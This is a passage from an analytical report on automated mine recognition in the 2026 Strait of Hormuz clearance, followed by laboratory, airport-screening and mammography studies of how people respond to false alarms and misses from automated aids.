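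## Clearing the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

About a fifth of the world's oil and gas passed through the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February 2026. Iran then laid mines in the strait, and US forces hunted for them from April to August. Unlike the researchers in the experiments, the US forces had no list of what was on the seabed, and they have published little about what they found.

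### The search

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, reports in *U.S. Forces Start Mine Clearance Mission in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) that the mission began on 11 April, when two American destroyers passed through the strait. A month later Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, told Congress that full-scale clearance was possible only in an "uncontested environment". In *US Navy forces must wait for 'uncontested environment' to clear mines*, Fabey also reports Caudle saying that crews depend heavily on intelligence to narrow their search.

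The Navy first cleared a route farther from Iran than the normal one. By early May it had spent weeks on this work and was warning ships that the normal route could be extremely hazardous, according to CBS News' *To avoid risk of mines, Navy directs ships on path farther* (2026). Ships kept using the alternative route, a southern channel close to Oman, while underwater drones scanned the main lane in the middle of the strait.

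The Financial Times later described the methods, and Stephen N R (2026) summarised its account for Gulf News in *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz*. Unmanned boats and underwater vehicles searched the seabed with high-resolution sonar. Small teams of divers then went out in inflatable boats, mostly at night, to fix explosive charges to suspected mines. Robotic craft could also destroy the mines. Axios' *Trump*, a report on the president's announcement that the mines were gone, adds that the military hired private companies to remove or detonate them. Neither account mentions ATR software or who reviewed the sonar images, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sorting was automatic.

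### How many mines there were

In March, CBS News reported about a dozen mines in the strait, while the Pentagon said it had no clear evidence of any. The Maritime Executive describes the two types that officials named: the Maham 3, which is moored below the surface, and the Maham 7, which lies on the bottom. Iran laid more mines in late April, according to Axios' *Iran deploys more mines in the Strait of Hormuz, sources say* (2026). i24NEWS's *US intelligence identifies at least 10 Iranian mines* reports that a later American assessment, which CBS also obtained, still put the number at 10 or more.

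On 26 June, the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, gave a far higher estimate of about 80 mines in the strait's historic shipping lanes, according to Bloomberg's *IMO Estimates There Are 80 Mines in Hormuz's Shipping Lanes* (2026). Capaccio and Ruffini report that Caudle said in July that he knew the number but would not give it, partly because it involved classified intelligence.

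The low and high figures may not conflict. The American assessment counted the mines US forces had identified, which is a minimum, while the UN agency estimated the total.

### Eleven mines among 200 objects

In its August report, Axios wrote that the drones had located more than 100 suspected mines. Four days later, Sputnik's *Only 11 Out of 200 Mine-Like Objects Found in Hormuz Were Actual* (2026) reported that over 200 mine-like objects had been found, of which 11 were mines. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it attributes these figures to US officials, as reported by Axios.

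If the count is right, at most 5.5% of the objects were mines, and crews dealt with about 17 harmless objects for each mine. That percentage is the PPV of the whole chain of sonar, software and people. It is weak evidence about the software alone, because the count may include only objects that analysts had already accepted. If analysts rejected nine flags for every one they kept, the software would have raised more than 2,000.

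No false alarm rate or false classification density for the operation is public. The number of mines missed is also unknown.

The 11 mines found are close to the American count of 10 or more, but if crews searched mainly where intelligence had already reported mines, the two numbers would agree even with many mines elsewhere. The UN agency's estimate of 80 is harder to reconcile with the result, because finding 11 of 80 would be a hit rate of 14%, which is very poor for a search lasting months. More likely, the estimate was too high or included mines that were outside the search area, had drifted, or had been removed earlier.

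### What "cleared" means

PBS reports that in April Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the military was confident it could clear "any mines that we identify". A navy can keep that promise by destroying every mine it finds, even if it misses others. On 25 August President Trump said that all mines in the strait's international waters had been removed or detonated. Two days later Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said in a video that the internationally recognised transit routes were "free of Iranian sea mines". Binnie quotes both statements in *CENTCOM commander says mines cleared from Hormuz shipping lanes*. These claims go further than Hegseth's because they mean that no mine was missed, though Cooper's covers a smaller area than Trump's.

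American allies privately doubted the US commander's claim that the strait's shipping lanes were free of mines. People familiar with the allies' assessments told Bloomberg that the operation had probably made progress but had not cleared all of the 80 to 150 mines the allies believed Iran had laid. *US Commander Declares Hormuz Shipping Lanes Are Mine-Free* (Harney, 2026) also reports the American reply that those figures were outdated. Neither side published a hit rate, so the number of mines found cannot show whether the lanes were clear.

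The number that remain can be estimated if the hit rate is known. Here the hit rate has to cover every stage from detection to neutralisation. If every possible total was equally likely before the search, then

expected mines remaining = (mines found + 1) × (1 − hit rate) / hit rate

chance that none remain = hit rate ^ (mines found + 1)

The added 1 is there because a search that finds nothing does not prove that an area is empty. The table applies the formulas to a search that finds 11 mines. Its last two columns show the results if a second, independent search with the same hit rate finds no more.

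| Hit rate of each search | Mines remaining after one search | Chance of none | Mines remaining after a clean second search | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6 | 54% | 0.03 | 97% |
| 90% | 1.3 | 28% | 0.1 | 89% |
| 70% | 5.1 | 1% | 1.2 | 32% |
| 50% | 12 | under 0.1% | 4 | 3% |

Even at a 90% hit rate, one search leaves more than a two-in-three chance that at least one mine remains. If a second search finds nothing, that chance falls to about one in nine.

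A second search also helps estimate the hit rate. If the first search finds 11 mines and an equally good second search finds two more, each probably finds about 82% of the mines present, because the ratio of the second count to the first, 2/11, estimates the share that a search misses. Numbers this small give only a rough estimate, but it comes from the strait rather than a test range.

A second search helps only if it can find mines the first one missed. If three mines are buried under sediment that the sonar cannot penetrate, a second pass with the same sonar will miss all three and wrongly suggest that the area is clear. Using a different sensor or direction of travel gives a better check. A second team reviewing the same recordings can catch the first team's mistakes, but it cannot find a mine the sonar never recorded.

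Safe crossings are limited evidence that the strait is clear of mines. CENTCOM says more than 4,000 commercial ships have crossed under American protection (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Strike Reveals Iran Is Still Trying to Mine Strait of Hormuz*). If none hit a mine, the average risk per crossing was probably below about 1 in 1,300. That estimate is useful to a shipowner, but many of those ships used the southern channel, so their crossings provide little evidence about the main lane. Many ships could also pass near a Maham 3 mine unharmed, because it detects vessels from only about 10 feet away, according to a munitions database cited by The Maritime Executive.

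A navy can leave mines in waters that ships avoid, provided it says which waters those are. Scott Savitz, a naval researcher at the RAND Corporation, told Fortune (2026) that some areas still hold mines from the world wars because clearing them would take so much time and money. Shipping executives and security advisers told the Financial Times that they were confident about the southern section of the strait, near Oman, but less sure about the rest.

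A declaration that shipping routes are clear can also go out of date. On 30 August, days after Cooper's video, US forces struck rocket launchers that they said were preparing to fire mines into the strait. On 29 November an American aircraft destroyed an unmanned Iranian boat that, according to CENTCOM, was trying to lay more. CENTCOM said the main routes were still clear. Stickings and Watkins (2026), in *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip*, report that Iran kept claiming tankers had struck mines and that naval experts doubted the claims.

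If crews search again and find a mine, they will have to work out whether the first search missed it or Iran laid it afterwards. Knowing where some 190 harmless objects from the first search lie could help, because crews can set those aside and look for anything new, as long as they also check for mines laid beside them.

### Searches that recorded nothing

All these estimates assume that the sonar was working. The US Navy briefing that Spendley and Johnston obtained described training hunts in which crews learned only during post-mission analysis that their recordings were blank. The briefing took place nine months before the reported mining began and covered equipment belonging to the Littoral Combat Ships. Each mission with the ships' unmanned boats also needed more than four hours of maintenance beforehand and an hour and a half of calibration after launch. Operators responded by shortening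 the missions.

Hunterbrook Media, which published the article, has an affiliated investment firm that may trade on its reporting, but it said the firm held no related positions when the article was published. The Pentagon declined to comment. DOT&E found that it lacked the data to judge the ships' mine-hunting equipment, as Michigan Public's *Is the U.S. Navy ready to clear sea mines* (2026) also reports. That finding is consistent with the briefing's description of immature equipment but does not confirm the blank recordings. It is also unclear whether the same boats and sonars searched the strait.

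A blank recording is especially dangerous in a filter arrangement because software that receives no image raises no flags, so the reviewer may take an unsearched strip for a clean one. In a cue arrangement, the reviewer would notice the blank at once. Software can remove the danger by reporting how much usable seabed it examined along with its flags. If a tenth of a lane has no data, a 90% hit rate on the rest becomes 81% for the whole lane.

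### Project AMMO

In April 2026 the Navy awarded Domino Data Lab, a San Francisco software company, a contract worth up to $99.7 million for Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations). Domino's platform connects other companies' tools for training ATR models, installing them on underwater drones and tracking their performance. Stone linked the award to the hunt for Iranian mines, but the published accounts of the clearance do not indicate whether drones in the strait used the software. According to Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026), the contract is also meant to extend the technology beyond mine hunting.

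When the project started in 2022, the Navy tied software updates to vehicle maintenance, so an improved model could wait months for installation. The team separated the two. In June 2024, Domino Data Lab (2024) said the time to retrain a model had fallen from 12 months to two weeks, and the time to install it from six months to two weeks. The company now gives six days for each.

Defence officials involved in the project have made similar claims. In 2024 Nick Ksiazek, the Marine Corps major leading it at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, told Bloomberg that the time to deploy a model had fallen from six months to less than a week. His colleague Alex Campbell said the technology had halved the time needed to search the seabed for mines, and that missions were two days shorter and needed 10 fewer sailors. These officials had a stake in the project too, and they gave no hit rates or false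 alarm rates.

The same report says that AI had mostly taken over telling fish traps from explosives in drone footage, and that sailors reviewed the images it sent them. The AI seems to have acted as a filter, so safety would depend on its hit rate, which nobody has published.

Faster retraining should help most when a navy meets an unfamiliar mine or moves to a different seabed. Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, told Reuters that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the strait in a week instead of a year. The navy would still have to get images of Iranian mines for the retraining.

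Images from the search are a lopsided source of training data, because developers, like operators, rarely learn about the mines that the software failed to flag. A model retrained on the objects reported from Hormuz would have about 190 new examples of harmless objects and 11 of mines, all of which had already been found. It might raise fewer false alarms on the next mission without finding any more of the mines that the old version missed. Operators would notice the drop in false alarms and might, without good reason, trust the software more when it flags nothing.

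### When the software changes under the operator

Operators who use one version of the recognition software for months learn the errors it tends to make. They may discover that it flags every fish trap, or that it often misses mines among sand ripples, and search the ripples themselves. An update can immediately make this knowledge out of date, even if the new version is better overall.

In a hypothetical test area with 100 dummy mines, the old version of the software flags 80. The operator knows where it is weak, searches those places carefully, and finds half of the other 20, for a total of 90. The new version flags 85, because it picks up 16 mines that the old one missed but misses 11 that the old one caught. An operator who keeps searching only the old weak spots finds two of the four mines still unflagged there and none of the 11 elsewhere. The total falls to 87, even though the new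 version flags more mines. An operator who knew the new weak spots, and found half of the mines in them, would bring the total to about 92.

Trust in flags can go out of date in the same way. If the old version was usually wrong about ripples, an operator may keep dismissing flags on ripples after retraining has fixed the fault.

Operators are unlikely to notice such changes within a week. At the middle threshold in the invented survey, for example, they would probably not notice if the software flagged seven of ten mines instead of about eight. Testers also have difficulty detecting changes, because they need about 140 known targets to measure a hit rate of around 90% to within five percentage points either way, and they need to test every new version. Reusing one set of images saves time, but developers may gradually tune their models to it.

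The laboratory studies at Dalhousie give only limited guidance on software updates. The aid's reliability changed gradually and without announcement in both studies, and their findings conflicted on whether participants' trust changed with it. A software update is a sudden change that a navy can announce. The navy could run the old and new versions on the same recordings and show operators the objects that only one version flagged, including mines that the new version misses. This would take an hour or two of training and would be more useful than telling operators that accuracy has risen by five points.

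Domino presents rapid updates as a reason for greater trust. In Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*, Commodore Shaun Lieb says that his task force, which used the software, updated models quickly while "remaining confident in their performance". The page gives no error rates to justify that confidence. Stone reports that the platform lets the Navy monitor models in the field and identify failures. This monitoring could provide some error rates, though mainly for objects that someone later inspects.

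John Babick, writing on CIMSEC's *Future Tech* page in July 2026 from the point of view of a destroyer's second-in-command, said that sailors have to trust onboard AI enough to use it, but not so much that they stop thinking for themselves. He also asked what happens when the AI is unavailable and the crew has not trained to work without it. Frequent updates make that question more pressing for mine hunters, since crews who rely on the latest model may get little practice at searching without one.

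### Specialist crews and speed

Robinson told Reuters that mine hunting used to be a job for ships and was becoming one for AI. A blocked strait holds up a large part of the world's oil, so there is a strong argument for moving quickly. Automation also keeps people away from the mines, which is why a Navy official quoted in AFCEA's *Autonomous Systems May Take Man Out of Minefields for U.S. Navy* (2026) saw potential for it to replace people. It had not done so in Hormuz. Retired Navy captain Bill Hamblet told the Financial Times, in remarks that The Jerusalem Post repeated, that after the search a diver usually still has to approach the mine and place a charge.

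In *Why Modern Navies Still Need a Mine Countermeasures Force*, published that September, Vianello and Giorguli argue that a strait can be open to warships but still closed to trade, because shipowners and insurers stay away while they suspect mines. The two mine-warfare advocates, a retired Italian admiral and a retired Italian master chief petty officer, want navies to keep a credible, deployable mine countermeasures force because someone has to verify that the mines have been cleared and restore confidence.

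Insurance prices give their argument some support. The Financial Times reported that cover could cost up to ten times its prewar level, or about $10 million for a typical supertanker. But those prices also reflect the risk from missiles and drones. These had hit many ships, while maritime authorities had confirmed no mine strikes by early September, so better mine hunting would have removed only part of the cost.

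Vianello and Giorguli make a stronger case for verification than for any particular kind of crew. An automated search with a well-tested hit rate could reassure an insurer more than a specialist crew whose hit rate nobody had measured. But testing the software takes people who can plant realistic targets, recognise a bad recording and judge the contacts that the software gets wrong, and those skills fade without use. The officer in the Navy briefing warned that Littoral Combat Ship crews, who also have to prepare for missile strikes and boarding operations, may not be practising mine hunting at all.

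## How people respond to automated cues in laboratories and at airports

Most research on how false alarms change people's behaviour has studied students in laboratories and airport baggage screeners rather than mine hunters. Researchers set how often an aid gives a false alarm or misses a target, then count how often people follow it. This lets them measure compliance with the aid's alarms separately from reliance on its silence.

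### A joystick, a gauge and two kinds of error

Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance from reliance in work published in 2001 and 2004. If the two are independent, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006) with 32 students who did two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to track a drifting target on the upper half of a screen. On the lower half, they had to use mental arithmetic to work out whether a gauge had left its safe range, which it did in 40 of the 80 trials.

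A quarter of the students had no aid, and a quarter had a perfect one. The rest had one of two aids that were each right in 60% of trials. One signalled all 40 gauge failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The other gave no false alarms but signalled only eight of the failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
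|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) to gauge failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time after a true alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alarms as quickly as those with the perfect aid, so misses had not reduced their compliance. But they watched the gauge themselves rather than relying on the aid's silence. They caught about 95% of the failures the aid missed, though their tracking suffered.

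Students whose aid was prone to false alarms accepted 93% of its true alarms but took more than a second longer to do so, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They also tracked the target poorly before any alarm sounded. This aid never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms damaged both compliance and reliance.

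Students may also have tracked poorly because they looked at the gauge before the aid sounded. This would have been sensible, since the aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials and they could expect to have to check the gauge within seconds. The researchers considered this explanation, and also suggested that the frequent alarms were distracting, or that false alarms were so noticeable that students came to see the aid as generally unreliable. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and each group had only seven or eight people.

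In the experiment, relying less on the automation meant watching the gauge, which took attention away from the joystick. In mine hunting, however, a sonar operator who relies less on the software to flag every mine may find some that it missed.

### Results that disagree

Other experiments show a different pattern. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that alerts prone to misses harm people's performance more than alerts prone to false alarms do.

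In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (2018), Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues also found false alarms more harmful than misses, but they saw no cry-wolf effect. They asked 140 students and online workers to click on every tank in a series of grassland scenes, where a tank-shaped icon marked each supposed tank. In half the design, the errors were misses (tanks without an icon), and in the other half they were false alarms (houses with one). The share of correct marks varied from 25% to 100%.

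Missing icons never made people worse at finding tanks than they were without help, but false icons did, even when false icons were fairly rare and every real tank was marked. As false icons became more common, participants clicked on more of the marked houses, whereas people who distrust an aid should accept fewer of its marks. Participants also spent less time on each scene. Monfort and colleagues suggest that they were overwhelmed and gave up. Trust ratings were similar for both kinds of error, so they did not reflect the difference in performance.

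The comparison was not quite even, because the number of real tanks also differed. At 25% reliability, participants with false icons had 9 tanks to find among 27 marked houses, while those with missing icons had 36 tanks. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, so the false icons may not have caused all the extra misses.

### Matching responses to the reliability of alarms

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described the cry-wolf effect in a 1983 book. In 1995 James Bliss and colleagues reported a more specific pattern, called probability matching, in which most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If three-quarters of the alarms are true, most people respond to about three-quarters of them.

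Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot check the alarms. If 75% of alarms are true, responding to every alarm would be right 75% of the time, but responding to a random three-quarters of them would be right only 62.5% (0.75² + 0.25²).

At some airports, explosives detection software draws red frames on the X-ray image of a bag. The screener can check these cues before deciding whether to send the bag for a search, and also has to look for guns and knives. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, gave 122 screeners simulated versions of such software. A newsletter from CASRA, a Swiss centre for security research, gives the details (*Science & Security Issue 25*, 2021).

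| | Like current machines | Fewer false alarms | Active for a quarter of bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| PPV | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Alarms the screeners accepted | 28% | 48% | 32% |

Each time, the share of alarms that screeners accepted was close to the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that were true. Both probability matching and perfect screening could produce this result. If 30% of alarms are true, a screener who accepts every true alarm and no false ones accepts 30% of all alarms. A screener who picks 30% at random accepts the same share but misses, on average, 70% of the flagged explosives.

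The real screeners were somewhere in between. They accepted true alarms more often than false ones, so they were not choosing at random. They dismissed most false alarms, so the software that resembled current machines led to about as many needless searches as the versions with a quarter of its false alarm rate. But with that software, they ignored about half of the true alarms on bare explosives and caught fewer of these explosives than the software would have alone. Bare explosives have no wires or detonator and can look like a harmless lump of organic material.

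Screeners learn to recognise the parts of complete bombs, and they found between 79% and 88% of these bombs with every version, including the one that flagged only about a fifth of them. The cry-wolf effect was therefore strongest where screeners had the most trouble judging the image for themselves. A navy that records only how many flags its operators accept would not detect this effect. It would need known targets to count accepted mines separately from accepted rocks.

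### Whether ignoring alarms is rational

Some researchers regard low compliance as a bias, but it can also be a reasonable response to alarms that are usually wrong. Whether it is reasonable depends on the cost of each error and on whether the person can check. Someone who cannot check should act on an alarm if

PPV × cost of a miss > (1 − PPV) × cost of a needless response

At the middle threshold in the invented mine survey, the PPV is 2.5%. At that value, acting on a flag without looking at the image is worthwhile if missing a mine is more than about 40 times as bad as a needless visit, so dismissing these flags without looking is hard to defend, even though nearly all are false. But someone who can check the image should require clearer evidence as the PPV falls.

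Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, hid bombs in laptops and other electrical devices. Some screeners saw the devices in separate trays, and others saw them inside packed bags, where they are harder to inspect. The software flagged 12 of the 16 bombs and 34 harmless images, so its positive predictive value (PPV) was about 26%. The screeners knew its hit and false alarm rates and had practised with it.

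| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms accepted | 58% | 46% |
| False alarms accepted | 13% | 8% |
| Unflagged bombs missed | 60% | 82% |

The rates for flagged images imply a d′ of about 1.3 in both conditions, so the screeners could tell true alarms from false ones to some extent. Working backwards from the rule for choosing a threshold shows how bad a miss would have to be, relative to a needless search, to justify their choices. For devices in trays, missing a bomb would have to be about one and a half times as bad. For devices in bags, the two errors would have to be about equally bad.

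No airport would accept that. The screeners were right to want more evidence than an alarm alone, but they wanted far too much if a missed bomb could destroy an aircraft. The calculation is rough because it uses group averages, and a missed bomb in the experiment harmed nobody. The screeners may also have brought habits from their job, where needless searches delay passengers.

Together, the screeners and the software found about 54% of the bombs in trays and 39% of those in bags. Searching every flagged item would have found 75%. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports that people also underused automated advice in the laboratory. Participants had an aid with a d′ of 3 that also displayed its certainty in each judgement. They still performed almost as badly as the least efficient of the researchers' models for combining two opinions, and used the aid's advice much less efficiently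 than pairs of people use each other's.

Huegli and colleagues also conclude that the screeners in the 2022 study relied too much on the software when it raised no alarm, because they missed most of the unflagged bombs. If so, the same screeners who trusted the software's alarms too little also trusted the absence of an alarm too much. The evidence for excessive reliance is weaker, however. Each screener saw only four unflagged bombs, and these may have been hard to see. No group searched packed bags without the software, so there is no way to tell how many of the four an unaided screener would have found.

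### Easier bombs and misplaced frames

A later experiment with more recognisable bombs found no such problem. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analysed results from 99 screeners, who found between 90% and 93% of the bombs. The software flagged 75%, so the screeners found at least 60% of the unflagged ones. Bombs also appeared in 12% of images, compared with 4% in the 2022 study, and this may have kept the screeners more alert to them.

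The main purpose of the experiment was to study miscues, which are frames around something harmless in a bag that contains a real threat elsewhere. Some screeners had software whose errors were all miscues, some had software that gave only ordinary false alarms, and the rest had a mixture. Those who saw miscues missed more knives, by about eight percentage points. The software was meant to find only explosives, but its mistakes interfered with the search for knives.

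A miscue in a sonar image would be a rectangle that the software draws around a rock while a mine elsewhere in the image goes unmarked. The operator might correctly reject the rock, then move on without noticing the mine. This would count as a success if only the operator's responses to the marks were scored. The risk may be greatest with a type of mine that the software has not learned to recognise, because the operator must find it unaided while also checking the software's other marks.

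Huegli and colleagues recommend telling screeners to send every flagged bag for a second search, as earlier studies by the same group did. In most countries, the machines already send flagged bags automatically. Both policies remove the cry-wolf effect at the screen because the screener no longer decides whether to believe the alarm. According to CASRA, checkpoints can search every flagged bag without extra staff if the software flags about 5% of bags, but searching 20% is impractical.

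Mine hunters would find such a policy much harder to follow. Searching a bag again may take minutes, but checking a sonar contact again requires a vehicle or a diver. In the invented survey, checking every flagged contact would take 342 visits at the middle threshold. A stricter threshold would reduce the number of visits but miss more mines.

### Boxes on radar images and street scenes

Military researchers have tested cues in tasks closer to sonar review. In *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (1997), See, Davis and Kuperman showed 12 people 180 radar images twice, once with four boxes marking possible vehicles and once without. Each image contained a mobile missile launcher and two support vehicles, and participants had to click on the launcher.

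Participants located the launcher in 79% of images both with and without the boxes, but they were more confident when the boxes were present. They located it 88% of the time when the boxes marked all three vehicles, but only 71% of the time when all four boxes were false alarms.

See and colleagues conclude that boxes that are all wrong are worse than no aid. This is plausible, but their comparison does not establish it. The 71% with wrong boxes comes from images on which the software failed, while the 79% without boxes is an average over all the images, and those on which the software failed may also be harder for people. The effect also varied with the background. On open ground, participants found every launcher despite the false boxes. Along a line of trees, they found 61%, compared with an average of 80% without boxes. Comparing the same images with and without boxes would separate the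 harm done by the boxes from the difficulty of the images.

See and colleagues review earlier studies suggesting that a few false alarms per image can cancel out the benefit of cues. In a 1986 radar study, people found 67% of targets without help. With cues, they found 93% when the software produced no false alarms, 90% when it produced one per image, and 67% when it produced three. Participants in a 1980 study complained that more than four false alarms were distracting, but they also found too few disconcerting.

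Those limits do not transfer directly to mine hunting. One false alarm in an image with one target gives a PPV of 50%, and three give 25%. The middle threshold in the invented survey produces about 40 false alarms for each flagged mine, spread over images that mostly contain no mine.

Deza, Surana and Eckstein (2019), in *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search*, tested a modern neural network as a search aid. Their 120 participants searched rendered outdoor scenes for people holding weapons among a larger number of unarmed people. The network drew coloured boxes around the figures to show which ones it classified as armed. Each participant completed two 20-minute sessions, with the network's help in one, both or neither, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the aid from that of practice.

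For small targets, the network reduced participants' false alarms. But the researchers found no significant difference in d′ between people who had help in the second session and those who did not. With the network's help, participants who were initially better than it at finding targets outperformed it, but those who were initially worse still did not.

The boxes did help people search. Participants tended to look at a target by their third glance at the scene, and the weaker searchers got through more images in the time available. A cue can therefore save time without improving the judgement that follows. Deza and colleagues also gave the network an easier task than mine-hunting software has, because its boxes always fell on people and it only had to classify them as armed or unarmed.

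### The 70% estimate

In a 2007 review of earlier experiments, Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is worse than no aid. Designers could use this threshold as a minimum standard, but later results show that it depends on the kind of errors the aid makes.

The joystick experiment supports it only in part. Students with the two 60% aids, as a combined group, detected gauge failures less well than those with no aid, but the students with the miss-prone aid did not do significantly worse when considered separately. In a 1991 study of infrared images of ships, also reviewed by See and colleagues, aids that were right 70% or 90% of the time significantly improved identification, while one that was right half the time made no significant difference.

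Monfort and colleagues found no single minimum reliability. Their participants needed a more reliable system when the errors were false icons, and a still more reliable one when the tanks were far away. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people searched better with a system that missed as many as 70% of the targets than with no aid, because each target it marked left one fewer for them to find.

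People sometimes keep using an aid that no longer helps them. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, they may continue to depend on one whose reliability is below about 75%. Asking operators whether they still use the software is therefore not a reliable way to find out whether it helps them.

The percentage of correct judgements is also misleading when targets are rare. The PPVs in the 2020 airport study imply that roughly one image in eleven contained explosives. At that rate, the software that found 86% of the explosives judged about 81% of all images correctly, while the software that found only 21% judged about 88% correctly. Hügli and colleagues therefore recommend describing such software by its d′ and PPV instead of by accuracy alone.

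The problem is worse in the invented mine survey. At the lowest threshold, the software finds nearly all the mines but classifies only 69% of objects correctly. It would therefore fail a 70% accuracy standard that a program flagging nothing would pass easily.

### Rare targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even without an automated aid. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Wolfe and Michael Van Wert later attributed this low-prevalence effect to people wanting stronger evidence before reporting a target and giving up the search sooner.

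It is partly rational for searchers to want stronger evidence before they report a target. Ending the search sooner is more dangerous, because the searcher may never look at the target. Software could help by drawing the operator's eye to the mines it marks, as the neural network's boxes did for armed people in the street scenes.

These figures also help with the choice between the middle and lowest thresholds in the invented survey, where the lowest is worse only if it reduces the reviewer's hit rate by more than about 13 percentage points. Moving from the middle threshold to the lowest cuts the PPV roughly fourfold. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, a tenfold drop in prevalence, from 10% to 1%, reduced the hit rate by 14 points. If the same proportional drop has the same effect at lower prevalence, a fourfold drop would reduce it by about eight. The low-prevalence effect alone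 would then not make the lowest threshold worse, although fatigue over 26 hours of review could make up the difference.

None of the experiments here measured fatigue of that kind. European rules require airport screeners to take a break of at least ten minutes after at most 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening, and both Huegli studies with hidden or misplaced threats included such a break. The results come from people working in short spells, under better conditions than an operator with many hours of sonar recordings may have.

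Threats were also unusually common in the experiments. A quarter of the images in the 2025 study contained a bomb, gun or knife, and Huegli and colleagues expect miscues to do more harm at real checkpoints, where threats are much rarer.

### Inserted threats

Airports partly counter the low-prevalence effect with threat image projection, which inserts prerecorded X-ray images of weapons and bombs into the images of real passengers' bags. According to CASRA, this raises the share of images containing a prohibited item to about 2–4%. Airports and authorities also send testers through checkpoints with simulated threats. With both measures, about 1–2% of images contain real or simulated explosives.

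The insertions also let an airport measure how well its screeners perform at work, because it knows where it put the artificial bombs. It cannot know how many real ones they have missed.

At that prevalence, most alarms are still false. If software like that in current machines flagged the artificial explosives as often as real ones, its PPV would be between about 4% and 8%, far below the 30% in the 2020 experiment. If screeners continued to accept alarms roughly in proportion to the PPV, they would dismiss more true alarms at work than they did in the study. Inserting more threats would raise the PPV but give screeners more images to deal with.

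A navy could do something similar with sonar images, because researchers can already insert realistic artificial mines into them. Suppose it added 50 to the invented survey and the software flagged 42 of them at the middle threshold. The PPV would rise from 2.5% to about 13%, and the reviewer would need about 42 more minutes. If the reviewer accepted 38 of the 42, the navy would estimate the reviewer's hit rate on flagged mines at 90%, though 42 targets are too few for a precise estimate.

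The other eight artificial mines would have no flag. They would test whether a reviewer in a cue arrangement still searched the unmarked seabed, though a reviewer in a filter arrangement would never see them. Spreading all 50 mines through the recordings would also show whether the reviewer found fewer in the sixth hour than in the first, which would be a direct measure of alarm fatigue.

If operators learned to recognise the artificial mines by some flaw in the image, they could score well on the test while missing real ones. The navy would also have to remove every artificial mine from the contact list before sending out a vehicle, or crews would waste time looking for objects that do not exist.

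## Computer marks in breast cancer screening

Radiologists have used computer marks to help screen for breast cancer since the late 1990s. Like mine hunters, they search for rare targets that are easy to confuse with harmless objects, and missing one can be fatal. They are also experts, and in a large Swedish trial, 11 of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year.

Unlike sonar operators, radiologists eventually learn about many of their misses, because a missed cancer often grows until a doctor diagnoses it. Researchers can use cancer registries to find interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one. These are an imperfect record of misses, because some were not yet visible at the screening, and some missed cancers grow so slowly that they surface only years later.

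*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the half of the Swedish trial that used ordinary screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives another 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000. Together, these cancers affected about one woman in 150, or 0.67%, while mines made up 0.2% of the objects in the invented survey.

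In medical papers, "sensitivity" means the hit rate, not d′, and "specificity" means 100% minus the false alarm rate.

### Three hundred false marks for each cancer

The first programs, known as computer-aided detection (CAD), marked places in a mammogram (a breast X-ray) that might show cancer. The radiologist then decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammography in 1998 after early reader studies, in which radiologists read a selected set of old images. US public insurance covered it by 2002, and radiologists used it for 74% of mammograms in 2008, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

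One of these programs, ImageChecker, marked about 90% of cancers but placed an average of 2.06 marks per woman, as Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) report in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. With one cancer per 150 women, that is about 300 false marks for each cancer.

In a 2003 reader study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, the software marked 82% of the mammograms of women without cancer. If a program marks 90% of cancers and 82% of healthy women's mammograms, a mark somewhere on the mammogram raises the chance of cancer only from 0.67% to 0.74%, while the absence of marks lowers it to 0.37%. For the mammogram as a whole, the absence of marks is therefore more informative than their presence, although the position of a mark gives the radiologist additional information.

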